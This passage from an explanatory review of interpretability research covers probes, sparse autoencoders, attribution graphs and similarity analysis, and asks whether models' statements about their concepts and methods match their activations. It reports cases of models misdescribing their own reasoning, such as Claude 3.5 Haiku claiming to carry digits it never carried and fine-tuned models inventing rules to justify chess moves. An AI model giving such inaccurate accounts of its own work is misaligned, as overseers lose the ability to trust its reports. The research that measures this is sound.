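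Venkatesh then used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the network's last step to activations from intermediate layers, to see which number scored highest at each layer. In the larger model, the top number was 10 entering layer 26, and that layer's feedforward block changed it to 14. In the smaller model, layer 14's feedforward block changed it from 12 to 8. Venkatesh concluded that the models represent the correct count and that a late block overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer.

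There is good evidence that the block contributes to the larger model's error. When Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average output on lists of different words, the answer for ten apples changed from 14 to 11, and the answers for nine and eleven apples were correct. Separating the words with commas also fixed the count and reversed the block's influence. If the model's explanation for its mistake were that it had lost track of the list, that would be plausible but probably false.

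The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the smaller model. The number entering layer 14 was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples, so the block wasn't overwriting a correct answer there. Setting the block's output to zero never turned a wrong answer into the right one, and with 12 or 15 apples it changed the answer from 8 to 16. Even in the larger model, the number entering layer 26 was 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 apples.

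The probe's near-perfect score could also come from detecting the length of the prompt, since the prompts differed only in how many times they repeated the word. A network might register length without counting anything, which would also explain why the "count" was available after a single layer. The experiment shows that information equivalent to the count is present and doesn't determine the output. It leaves open whether the model ever had the answer in a form it could have given.

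### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find a model's features without such guidance. An autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on a large number of recorded activations. It translates each activation *h* into a much longer list *f*, most of whose entries should be zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

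*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*ₔ*f* + *b*ₔ

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*ₔ is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of *f* gives the strength of that feature. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation *ĥ*. The second part adds *λ* to the loss for every unit of feature strength, which encourages the autoencoder to describe each activation with few features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

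This penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn features that the network doesn't have. In the three-feature example from the previous section, "cat" was the direction (1, 0), "Paris" was (−0.5, 0.87), and a text about cats in Paris produced their sum, (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that had learned the true features would rebuild this activation perfectly, using two features at strength 1. At *λ* = 0.1, the penalty would be 0.2. A single feature for "cats in Paris", pointing in the direction (0.5, 0.87), would rebuild it equally well with a penalty of 0.1. An autoencoder with a spare entry therefore lowers its loss by learning the combination. Depending on the number of entries and the size of the penalty, autoencoders can divide the same activations into concepts in several ways, and a low loss doesn't show which one the network uses.

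*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

The part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to rebuild can also matter. For *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. On unfamiliar prompts, probes using the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on AUROC (where 1 is perfect) than probes using the original activations, so the autoencoder had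 lost some information about harmful intent.

That comparison was part of a larger test of whether autoencoders can do anything useful that simpler methods can't. The DeepMind team reasoned that a classifier based on a few meaningful features should work better in new situations than an ordinary probe, which can rely on any accidental difference in its training data. They trained both kinds on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training), and tested them on other datasets with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

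The ordinary probe was almost perfect on the new prompts, with an AUROC above 0.999. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority, citing this result and similar failures elsewhere.

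Autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe. However, the DeepMind post notes that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had matched this kind of result with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

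The researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because "harmful intent", as the data's labellers understood it, may not depend on only a few of those concepts. He suggested a fairer test: having a person review the features and remove those that shouldn't matter. He and his colleagues had earlier used this method to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender, without any data labelled by gender. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task.

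Marks's objection seems right about the single experiment, but it doesn't fully answer the team's wider complaint. One team member repeated that complaint in reply, saying that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find important tasks where they beat simple methods. The two sides were fairly close by the end of the exchange. Another DeepMind author described autoencoders as a way to make partial sense of activations, comparable to clustering, and Marks said he had always treated them that way.

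Later work hasn't restored the original hope. The artificial-data tests by Korznikov and colleagues came almost a year after DeepMind's post and support its conclusion. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the head of the DeepMind team explained that the team had given up on completely reverse-engineering models and would judge methods by whether they help with concrete safety problems. He cited a case at Anthropic where simple steering had worked better than more complex techniques. An autoencoder feature labelled "deception" is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but it doesn't establish that a model represents deception as a separate concept or uses that concept.

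### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are the most ambitious of these methods because they are meant to show how a model got from a prompt to its answer. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced them. Feedforward blocks mix their inputs in ways that are hard to follow, so the method replaces these blocks with components that are easier to interpret.

The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts what the feedforward blocks will add to the residual stream. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

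*ŷ*ₖ = Σ *D*ⱼ→ₖ *f*ⱼ, summed over all layers *j* ≤ *k*

Here *f*ⱼ is the list of active features at layer *j*, *D*ⱼ→ₖ contains the directions they write at layer *k*, and *ŷ*ₖ is the predicted output of the feedforward block there.

For a particular prompt, researchers then run the original model and fix its attention weights and the scaling factors that keep its activations at a manageable size. They also add an error node at every layer and position, which contains the transcoder's error there. With these values fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes these effects between all input tokens, active features, error nodes and candidate answers, and researchers prune the result until they can read it.

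In the spider example, a graph might show the token "webs" contributing 3 units to a "spider" feature, which raises the score of "8". It might also show an error node contributing 1 unit to the same feature. A quarter of the input to the "spider" feature would then come from something nobody has interpreted.

The replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on the prompt being studied, but this is no evidence that it works the same way. The match is exact because the error nodes absorb everything the transcoder misses (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Without the error nodes and the fixed attention weights, agreement drops sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a model running entirely on the transcoder's output has the same top prediction as the original on only about 50% of ordinary text prompts. This figure depends heavily on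 the model and the task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a small Qwen model on a narrow set of prompts.

Other quality scores look better because they measure something else. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, reaches a replacement score of about 0.8 on two small models. This score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through features rather than error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that if the graph is supposed to explain behaviour, how well the complete replacement imitates the model matters more than how well a transcoder imitates each block. Transcoders did worse on the first of these measures than simplified versions of the model's own neurons. The paper's subtitle adds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", which makes it unclear what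 the extra network contributes.

A graph also leaves out how the network computes its attention weights. It treats them as fixed, so it can show what information moved from "webs" to the end of the sentence but not why the network attended to "webs".

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. A review by several organisations on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, treats them as hypotheses that researchers then have to test by intervening in the original model. The graphs help researchers choose which of the many possible interventions to try. For example, if a graph suggests that a model used a "spider" step when asked how many legs an animal has, researchers can swap "spider" for "ant" in the original model. If the answer changes to "6", the swap shows that the step is real.

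### When several explanations fit

An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a network small enough to check every possibility. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then combine the results.

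Researchers can start by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that produces the right output without the rest. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly in a network with six hidden neurons. They then assigned a logical operation to each neuron in a circuit, in every way consistent with its activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations of the network in total.

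Researchers can also start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. They then patch those neurons and check that the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. In one study, two different algorithms both passed this test perfectly, in 159 different arrangements. Slightly larger networks had many more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

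Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from a network of this kind. Language models do a huge number of tasks with the same weights, which ought to reduce the freedom. Still, Yavuz found something similar in the questions about Simba and Scar. The 12 neurons could switch the answer on 28 questions, and on 17 of those, two non-overlapping groups of these neurons could each switch it alone. A statement like "these 12 neurons produce the answer" may be true and still give a misleading picture of how the model works.

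Two circuits can look different but describe the same mechanism, because an automatic search can keep different parts of a redundant mechanism each time. Makou and colleagues found this when they extracted 75 circuits from five small language models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". Circuits found with rare words had different connections from those found with common words, but the connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits did at least 99% as well as the full circuits.

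*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for variants of the same task sometimes overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples, which suggests that the model uses different methods for them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole attention heads and feedforward blocks are stable but look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but change from one set of examples to the next.

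Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may be harmless if all of them predict and control the network's behaviour. That is reasonable for someone who wants to fix a fault, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a model has described its method correctly. If the XOR network could also output a description of its method, such as "I checked whether at least one input was on", that description could agree with some of the perfect explanations and contradict others, and no test in the study would show whether it was correct.

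The more specific a model's statement about its reasoning is, the harder it is to confirm. If the statement gives an exact sequence of operations, a different sequence may fit the measurements equally well. The claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the concept of a spider to work out that an animal that spins webs has eight legs is much easier to defend, because any explanation of that answer has to account for the effect of swapping "spider" for "ant".

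## Whether the concepts a model states match the geometry of its activations

A model's claims about how concepts relate are easier to test than its claims about the exact steps it took. Researchers can ask a model whether a cat is more like a rat or a hammer, then measure whether its activation for "cat" is closer to its activation for "rat" or for "hammer". By repeating this with enough words, they can calculate how well the model's statements agree with its activations.

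### Comparing two tables of similarities

A model's similarity rating from 0 to 10 has no common scale with an activation made up of 4,096 numbers. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, instead compares only the relations between items. Suppose a model rates the similarity of each pair of four words, and researchers compute the cosine similarities between its activations for the same words. The numbers here are invented.

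| Stated | rat | meow | hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| **rat** | | 4 | 2 |
| **meow** | | | 0 |

| Activations | rat | meow | hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| **rat** | | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| **meow** | | | 0.05 |

The next step is to rank the six pairs in each table from most to least similar. The model's ratings put cat–meow first and cat–rat second, and the activations reverse those two. The other four pairs have the same rank in both tables. The rank correlation is

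*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Two pairs differ by one rank, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. A score of 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some studies use the Pearson correlation instead, which depends on the numbers themselves rather than their order. Here it is 0.86.

The word closest to "cat" differs between the ratings and the activations, even though their correlation is 0.94. Most of that correlation comes from both placing "hammer" far from the other words, which almost any system would do.

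### Asking for choices and associations

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, made this comparison for eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns. They used two tasks instead of asking for ratings. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it, repeating this for 313 rounds to cover all the other nouns. In the free-association task, the model wrote five words that a noun brought to mind, 126 times for each noun. Across the eight models, the two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials.

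Two nouns counted as similar if they led the model to similar responses. The group correlated these similarities with the cosine similarities between activations, then averaged the results over models, layers and prompts. For comparison, they did the same with FastText's fixed word vectors, BERT (an older Google language model), and the average geometry of the other seven models.

| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with the model's activations |
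|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

Forced choice recovered the geometry much better than free association, which did no better than FastText. Free association's weak result is probably a measurement problem. Each noun drew only about 22 different words on average, so many pairs of nouns shared few responses, which makes the distance between them hard to estimate. Compressing the table of responses to reduce this noise improved the match.

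Even the model's forced choices matched its activations only roughly. On average, one of the five nouns closest to a given noun in the model's choices was also among the five closest in its activations.

The other models' activations predicted the geometry of a model's activations far better than any of its own outputs did. Models that learn from similar text evidently arrange nouns in similar ways. A model's choices can therefore match its activations because both reflect how people use English nouns. If so, another model's choices might match those activations nearly as well.

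Schiekiera and colleagues tested how much a model's own responses helped predict the similarities between its activations for held-out nouns. FastText, BERT and the other models together explained about 57% of the variation. Adding the model's own forced choices raised this by about two percentage points, and adding its free associations raised it by only 0.2. The two-point gain is the study's best evidence that a model's choices reveal something specific to its own geometry.

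The group suggests that researchers could use forced choice to map closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see. Judging by these results, averaging the activations of open models would give a better map, as long as the closed model resembles them.

A classifier could tell with 99.96% accuracy which of the eight models had produced a set of forced choices, so the choices differ consistently between models. But those differences don't necessarily reflect the geometry of the models' activations. A classifier could also identify a model by, for example, a tendency to pick words near the start of the list.

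### When the answers are worse than the activations

A model's activations can also match human judgments well even when its answers are poor. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) used 2,539 sets of three words. For each set, at least 17 people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The researchers checked which of the two had the higher cosine similarity to the third in the activations of 32 models. They also asked the 15 models trained to follow instructions which word was closer in meaning.

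For four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, these are the shares of cases that agreed with the human majority:

| Parameters | Activations (best layer) | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 80% | 44% |
| 1.5 billion | 78% | 57% |
| 3 billion | 79% | 70% |
| 7 billion | 79% | 79% |

Individual people agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The smallest Qwen's activations agreed with the majority almost as often as a person did, while its answers did no better than guessing. Only 4% of those answers were invalid, so trouble with the format can't explain the gap. As with the miscounted apples, the activations contained the information, but the model didn't use it in its answers. A small model's statements about similarity are therefore poor evidence of how its activations are arranged.

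The agreement at 7 billion parameters is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study compared the activations and the answers separately with people rather than with each other. If the two differed from people on different sets of words, they could disagree with each other in as many as 42% of cases. The activation scores also come from whichever layer agreed best with people, which slightly inflates them.

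The title refers to a case in which most people said that "meow" was closer to "cat" than "rat" was, while "rat" was closer in the activations of every model without instruction training. Both answers are reasonable, because a rat is the same kind of thing as a cat and a meow is something a cat does. The question doesn't specify which kind of closeness it means, so a model could give either answer without misdescribing its activations.

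### Numbers as quantities and as text

Numbers have a similar ambiguity. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They then tested how well two measures of distance explained the ratings. One treats the numbers as quantities:

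*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|)

For positive numbers, this equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The other measure treats numbers as text and counts how many digits must be changed, added or removed to turn one into the other. The two measures can differ on which numbers are closest. For example, 785 is closer to 791 (a distance of 0.008) than to 685 (0.127) as a quantity, but closer to 685 as text because it differs from 685 in one digit and from 791 in two.

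On average, distance as quantities explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, distance as text explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. The researchers then marked the numbers as integers or as text, using programming notation such as int(785) or str(785). This changed how much each distance explained, but distance as text still explained 16% of the variation for numbers marked as integers.

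Llama-3.1-8B's activations encoded both the distance between numbers as quantities and the distance between them as text. Estimates from a probe trained to read the first had a correlation of 0.92 with it and 0.39 with the second. Some overlap between the two distances is unavoidable because numbers close in value often share digits. The probe read the activation from which the model was about to produce its rating, so the result is mainly evidence of how the model prepares a rating and weaker evidence of how it represents numbers in general.

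The ratings also turned out to be a poor guide to what models do with numbers elsewhere. Marjieh and colleagues told the models that they needed a compound at 785 parts per million and had to choose between test tubes at 685 and 791. On thousands of such problems, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 36.86% of the time, Llama-3.1-70B 11.38% and GPT-4o 0.02%. If the ratings reflected one geometry that a model used for every task, the models with the most text-like ratings should have made the most mistakes. But distance as text explained about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in those of Llama-3.1-70B, which made far more mistakes. (The study didn't include reasoning models, which could subtract the numbers before choosing.)

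### Whether a model's concepts hold together across tasks

An earlier study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), drew a sweeping conclusion from this kind of inconsistency. It estimated the similarities among 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, in three ways: from lists of features, judgments about which of two words was closer to a third, and ratings of pairs.

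People's answers agreed well across the three tasks. Any two tasks shared between 72% and 96% of the variation in their similarities, even though the features came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgments from Americans. GPT-3's ratings shared less than half of the variation with its results on either of the other tasks. Suresh and colleagues concluded that language models may lack the stable core of concepts that underlies human behaviour.

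A 2023 study also compared GPT-3's answers with the model's internal vectors. Here too, narrow questions worked better than open ones or direct ratings. The closest match came from yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether alligators are ectothermic. Similarities based on those answers shared 66% of their variation with the internal vectors.

GPT-3 is now several generations old. The choice of concepts also probably made people look more consistent than they are, because anyone who separates tools from reptiles gets much of the structure right on any task.

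Later evidence from activations also counts against the idea that models have no stable core. Xu and colleagues found that the arrangement of concepts in LLaMA3-70B stabilized as they added examples to the prompt. They also compared it with dozens of other open models, and those with arrangements more like LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on a range of language and reasoning tests (a rank correlation of 0.83). However, they varied the examples within a single task and measured activations, whereas Suresh and colleagues varied the task and mostly measured answers. Both could be right if a model has a fairly stable arrangement of concepts and different questions use different parts of it.

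Post-training can also make a model's answers to related questions conflict. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to match words with the names Julia and Ben. It often linked Julia with "home", "parent" and "wedding", and Ben with "office", "management" and "salary". When asked directly whether women are bad at management, it warned against stereotypes. Ku and colleagues see the word-matching as evidence of hidden associations, but a model could associate names with words because they occur together in text, without treating women as worse managers. GPT-4's activations aren't public, so outside researchers can't check which answer fits them better.

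### When the measurement of activations is at fault

A mismatch between a model's statements and its activations may come from how the activations were collected. In the study by Schiekiera and colleagues, the average correlation between activations and forced choices was 0.46 when the activations came from a prompt with the task's instructions, and 0.35 when they were averaged over 50 ordinary sentences containing the noun. The layer with the highest correlation also changed, from about 30% of the way up the network to about 72%. Across models and prompts, the correlation ranged from 0.08, for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sentences, to 0.55, for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice prompt. Testing only Qwen with ordinary sentences would have suggested that its choices were almost unrelated to its activations.

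Reporting only the best result across all layers and prompts has the opposite problem, since one of many attempts may score well by luck. Choosing the layer with one set of words and testing it on another would avoid this.

Position in the text also matters, as it did for the weekday circle. At the end of a prompt, the activations for two texts with similar meanings may be far apart if the texts require different next tokens. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) addresses this by comparing the activations of small models, trained on artificial languages, with two ideal similarity tables, one based only on the text's meaning and the other only on the output it requires.

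Cosine similarity can also mislead. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents being an animal and the second represents a connection with cats. Then "cat" is (1, 1), "rat" is (1, 0) and "meow" is (0, 1), and "cat" has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the others. If the network doubles the first entry, "cat" becomes (2, 1) and "rat" becomes (2, 0). The similarity of "cat" to "rat" rises to 0.89 and its similarity to "meow" falls to 0.45, even though the activations carry the same information and the next layer's weights could undo the doubling. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that RSA is sensitive to this kind of scaling and to features that a network stores more than once.

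As a result, networks that do the same thing can look different. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks computed whether a sum was odd or even, each from different inputs. They looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple features. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) proves that, in a simplified kind of network, the weights can drift without changing the network's function while its table of similarities varies unpredictably. The table is a reliable guide to the function only if something forces the network towards one particular representation.

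Some mismatches arise because the cosine between two activations is the same in either order, while a person may find A more like B than B like A. Ku and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgments break the mathematical rules of distance. A model that learned from human text could break the same rules in its answers, and cosines would then not fully match them.

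### Kinds of reasoning step

The same approach works for kinds of reasoning as well as word meanings. When a model writes "the area of a circle is πr²", a reader would say it is recalling a formula. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such categories also appear in activations in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They collected chains of thought for math problems from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, and had GPT-5 sort passages into eight kinds of step, including recall, deduction, arithmetic and breaking a problem into parts.

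Probes could distinguish the kinds of step in passages not used to train them. For Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC was 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier that used only the words in the passage and 0.718 for one that used only the passage's position in the chain of thought. Words that occurred in two kinds of step had similar activations in the early layers, but their activations diverged by kind of step in the middle layers. Blocking attention from a step's first token to the previous 30 tokens weakened the signal for that step, so the signal depends partly on what came before.

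Jeong and colleagues overstate their result when they call this a "faithful representational correspondence" between the text and the activations. GPT-5 assigned the labels from the text alone, so the study shows only that activations reflect what kind of step the text appears to contain. The probe also had an advantage in the comparison with the word-based classifier, because activations contain information from everything the model has read so far. The labels are imperfect too. On 81 passages where most human annotators agreed, GPT-5 chose the same label 64 times.

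In chains of thought that led to wrong answers, the signal was nearly as strong in steps with errors (AUROC 0.955) as in similar steps without them (0.971). A model can therefore represent a passage as arithmetic whether or not the arithmetic is correct. The researchers didn't test whether changing these activations would change what the model does next.

### Puzzles that people would group differently

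The match was weaker for more abstract concepts. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 visual puzzles in which a model sees three examples of a coloured grid being transformed and has to work out the rule. Each puzzle belongs to one of 16 concepts, such as "Inside and Outside", which includes both recolouring the lines inside a container and removing the pixels between two lines. A person given the list of concepts picked the intended one for 96.75% of the puzzles.

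The researchers recorded activations after the model had read the three examples, then measured how often a puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same label than to those of one with a different label. Chance would give 50%. At layer 39 of Qwen3.5-27B, the score was 73.4% when the label was the action the puzzle required, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 64.5% when it was the concept. The score for actions fell only to 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so the grouping doesn't come mainly from appearance.

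If Qwen said that a puzzle was about inside and outside, it would be naming a concept that people recognise but that isn't the main way its activations group the puzzles. The statement could still be true, since a score of 64.5% is well above chance. The comparison is also less clear because half of the 16 concepts, such as "Copy" and "Count", are themselves actions. Mondorf and colleagues didn't ask the model to name the concepts, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown whether it relies on these groupings to solve the puzzles.

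The difference between the two studies may also be partly due to their methods. Jeong and colleagues trained probes, which can detect a property even if it makes up a small part of the activation. Mondorf and colleagues measured distances between whole activations, which depend mostly on the properties that vary most. A probe might detect "Inside and Outside" in Qwen's activations as easily as the probes for reasoning steps detected deduction.

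## Whether a model describes the method it used

Checking a model's description of its method requires knowing which steps it used. Addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers have a fairly detailed picture of those steps.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. In the first, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The second contains a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

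The two paths determine the answer only in combination. If the first narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, and the second determines that it ends in 5, the sum must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The graph contains no step that carries a 1 from the ones to the tens.

The researchers then asked Haiku for the same sum in a chat. After it answered "95", they asked how it got that. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for "95" in this conversation contained the same features as before, so Haiku hadn't switched to the schoolbook method for the chat.

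There is good evidence that Haiku uses the addition-table feature. The feature is also active in text without a plus sign, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The evidence that Haiku doesn't carry is weaker, because every attribution graph omits part of the computation. But carrying would add little, since the estimate already determines the tens digit.

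### Why doing and describing can come apart

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A network can predict "95" after "36+59=" using any weights that give the right digits, but to predict the reply to "How did you get that?", it has to write what people write there, which is an explanation of carrying. The training text can't have described Haiku's two paths, because they formed during that training.

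Haiku had the vocabulary for a closer explanation, such as "I estimated about 92 and knew it had to end in 5", which is how some people do mental arithmetic. But the features that computed the sum don't seem to be linked to the text explaining it.

### Addition on a set of dials

Other models also add without carrying, as far as anyone can tell. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number *a* is close to

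helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets contain nine numbers, which the matrix *C* places in activation space. Each *T* works like a dial on which counting up by *T* makes one full turn. On the dial for 10, one unit is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees (the position for 6) and 59 at 324 degrees (the position for 9). Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position for 5. On the dial for 100, one unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position for 95. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on that dial that it probably indicates the approximate size, while the dials with smaller *T* determine the exact number. If so, the calculation is split between the dials much as it is between Haiku's two paths.

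To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's activation with the one the helix formula gives for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real activation and 3.09 when they used a nine-term polynomial. The helices for both numbers reach the last position mostly through attention in layers 9 to 14. Feedforward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into scores for the answer.

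How the middle blocks produce the third helix from the first two is less clear. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe the blocks rotate the helices like the hands of a clock, but they also cite work that attributes arithmetic to many separate rules of thumb stored in particular neurons. The helix did worse than a general-purpose compression of the activations on whole-number division and multiplication by 1.5. So even a model that correctly described its addition as rotation might be wrong to describe its multiplication the same way.

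### Tasks with a known rule

In experiments published in February 2026, researchers chose the rules themselves, whereas those studying addition first had to discover the model's method. The February researchers trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to solve four tasks without writing any intermediate text, then asked the models to explain their answers and state the rules.

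In one task, each prompt contained one table matching Greek letters to numbers and another matching numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model had to look up both numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and name the colour for the difference. If α was 9 and β was 4, the answer was the colour listed for 5. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed with each prompt, so a model that kept getting the colour right must have computed something equivalent to the difference.

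The other tasks were sorting numbers, chess puzzles and Hot Square Capture, an invented game on a 4×4 board in which a piece can capture only when it moves from certain squares. Training improved accuracy on all four tasks. But in chess and Hot Square Capture, the explanations didn't improve along with the moves, and the models typically made up rules to justify the moves. They could explain sorting, though not reliably, but the sorted list, which they could see, made the rule obvious.

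Correct explanations could also be lucky guesses. In a version of the lookup that used addition, the model often stated the rule correctly, but it had guessed the same rule about as often before any training.

Both models are small, and larger ones might do better. However, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and letting both models reason in writing while they learned Hot Square Capture didn't help. Both learned to play, but neither learned to state the rules, and gpt-oss-20b still answered that it didn't know them.

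The training is a bigger problem for the experiment than the size of the models. It was so narrow that the models often did worse on slight variations of a task, and long training on chess damaged their ability to write about chess. A model that answers questions about chess with a move can't explain its moves, even if it has the information to do so. Models have been better at describing simpler methods. In other work, models trained to estimate house prices could report how much weight they had learned to give each factor.

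### Rules inferred from examples

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, avoided the damage from narrow training by putting the task in the prompt. They showed 100 or 200 labelled cases to four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each case had seven or eight attributes that could be low, medium or high. A hidden rule determined the labels. For example, a case might be positive if its second attribute was high and its fifth was low. The cases ruled out every other rule of the same kind.

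The models labelled new cases correctly 67 to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rules they stated gave the correct label for the same cases only 50 to 63% of the time. These rules gave the wrong label for about a third or more of the cases that the models had labelled correctly without them. The models did much better when the researchers gave them the correct rule, so applying a rule wasn't the main difficulty.

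The hidden rules used at most four attributes, but the models listed about seven on average and never gave exactly the right set.

These results show that the models weren't labelling cases by the rules they stated, but not that they had the correct rule internally and failed to express it. A model can label a new case by its resemblance to the examples, without forming any rule, and this might produce accuracy of 67 to 83%. A model that compared whole cases would depend on nearly every attribute, so its overlong list might be a fair account of what influenced it.

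Training gave clearer evidence that stating a rule and applying it are separate skills. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, only to state rules, it recovered 96% of them, but its accuracy in applying them to new cases fell from 64% to 50%. Training on both skills together brought both to about 97%.

### Correct explanations, wrong answers

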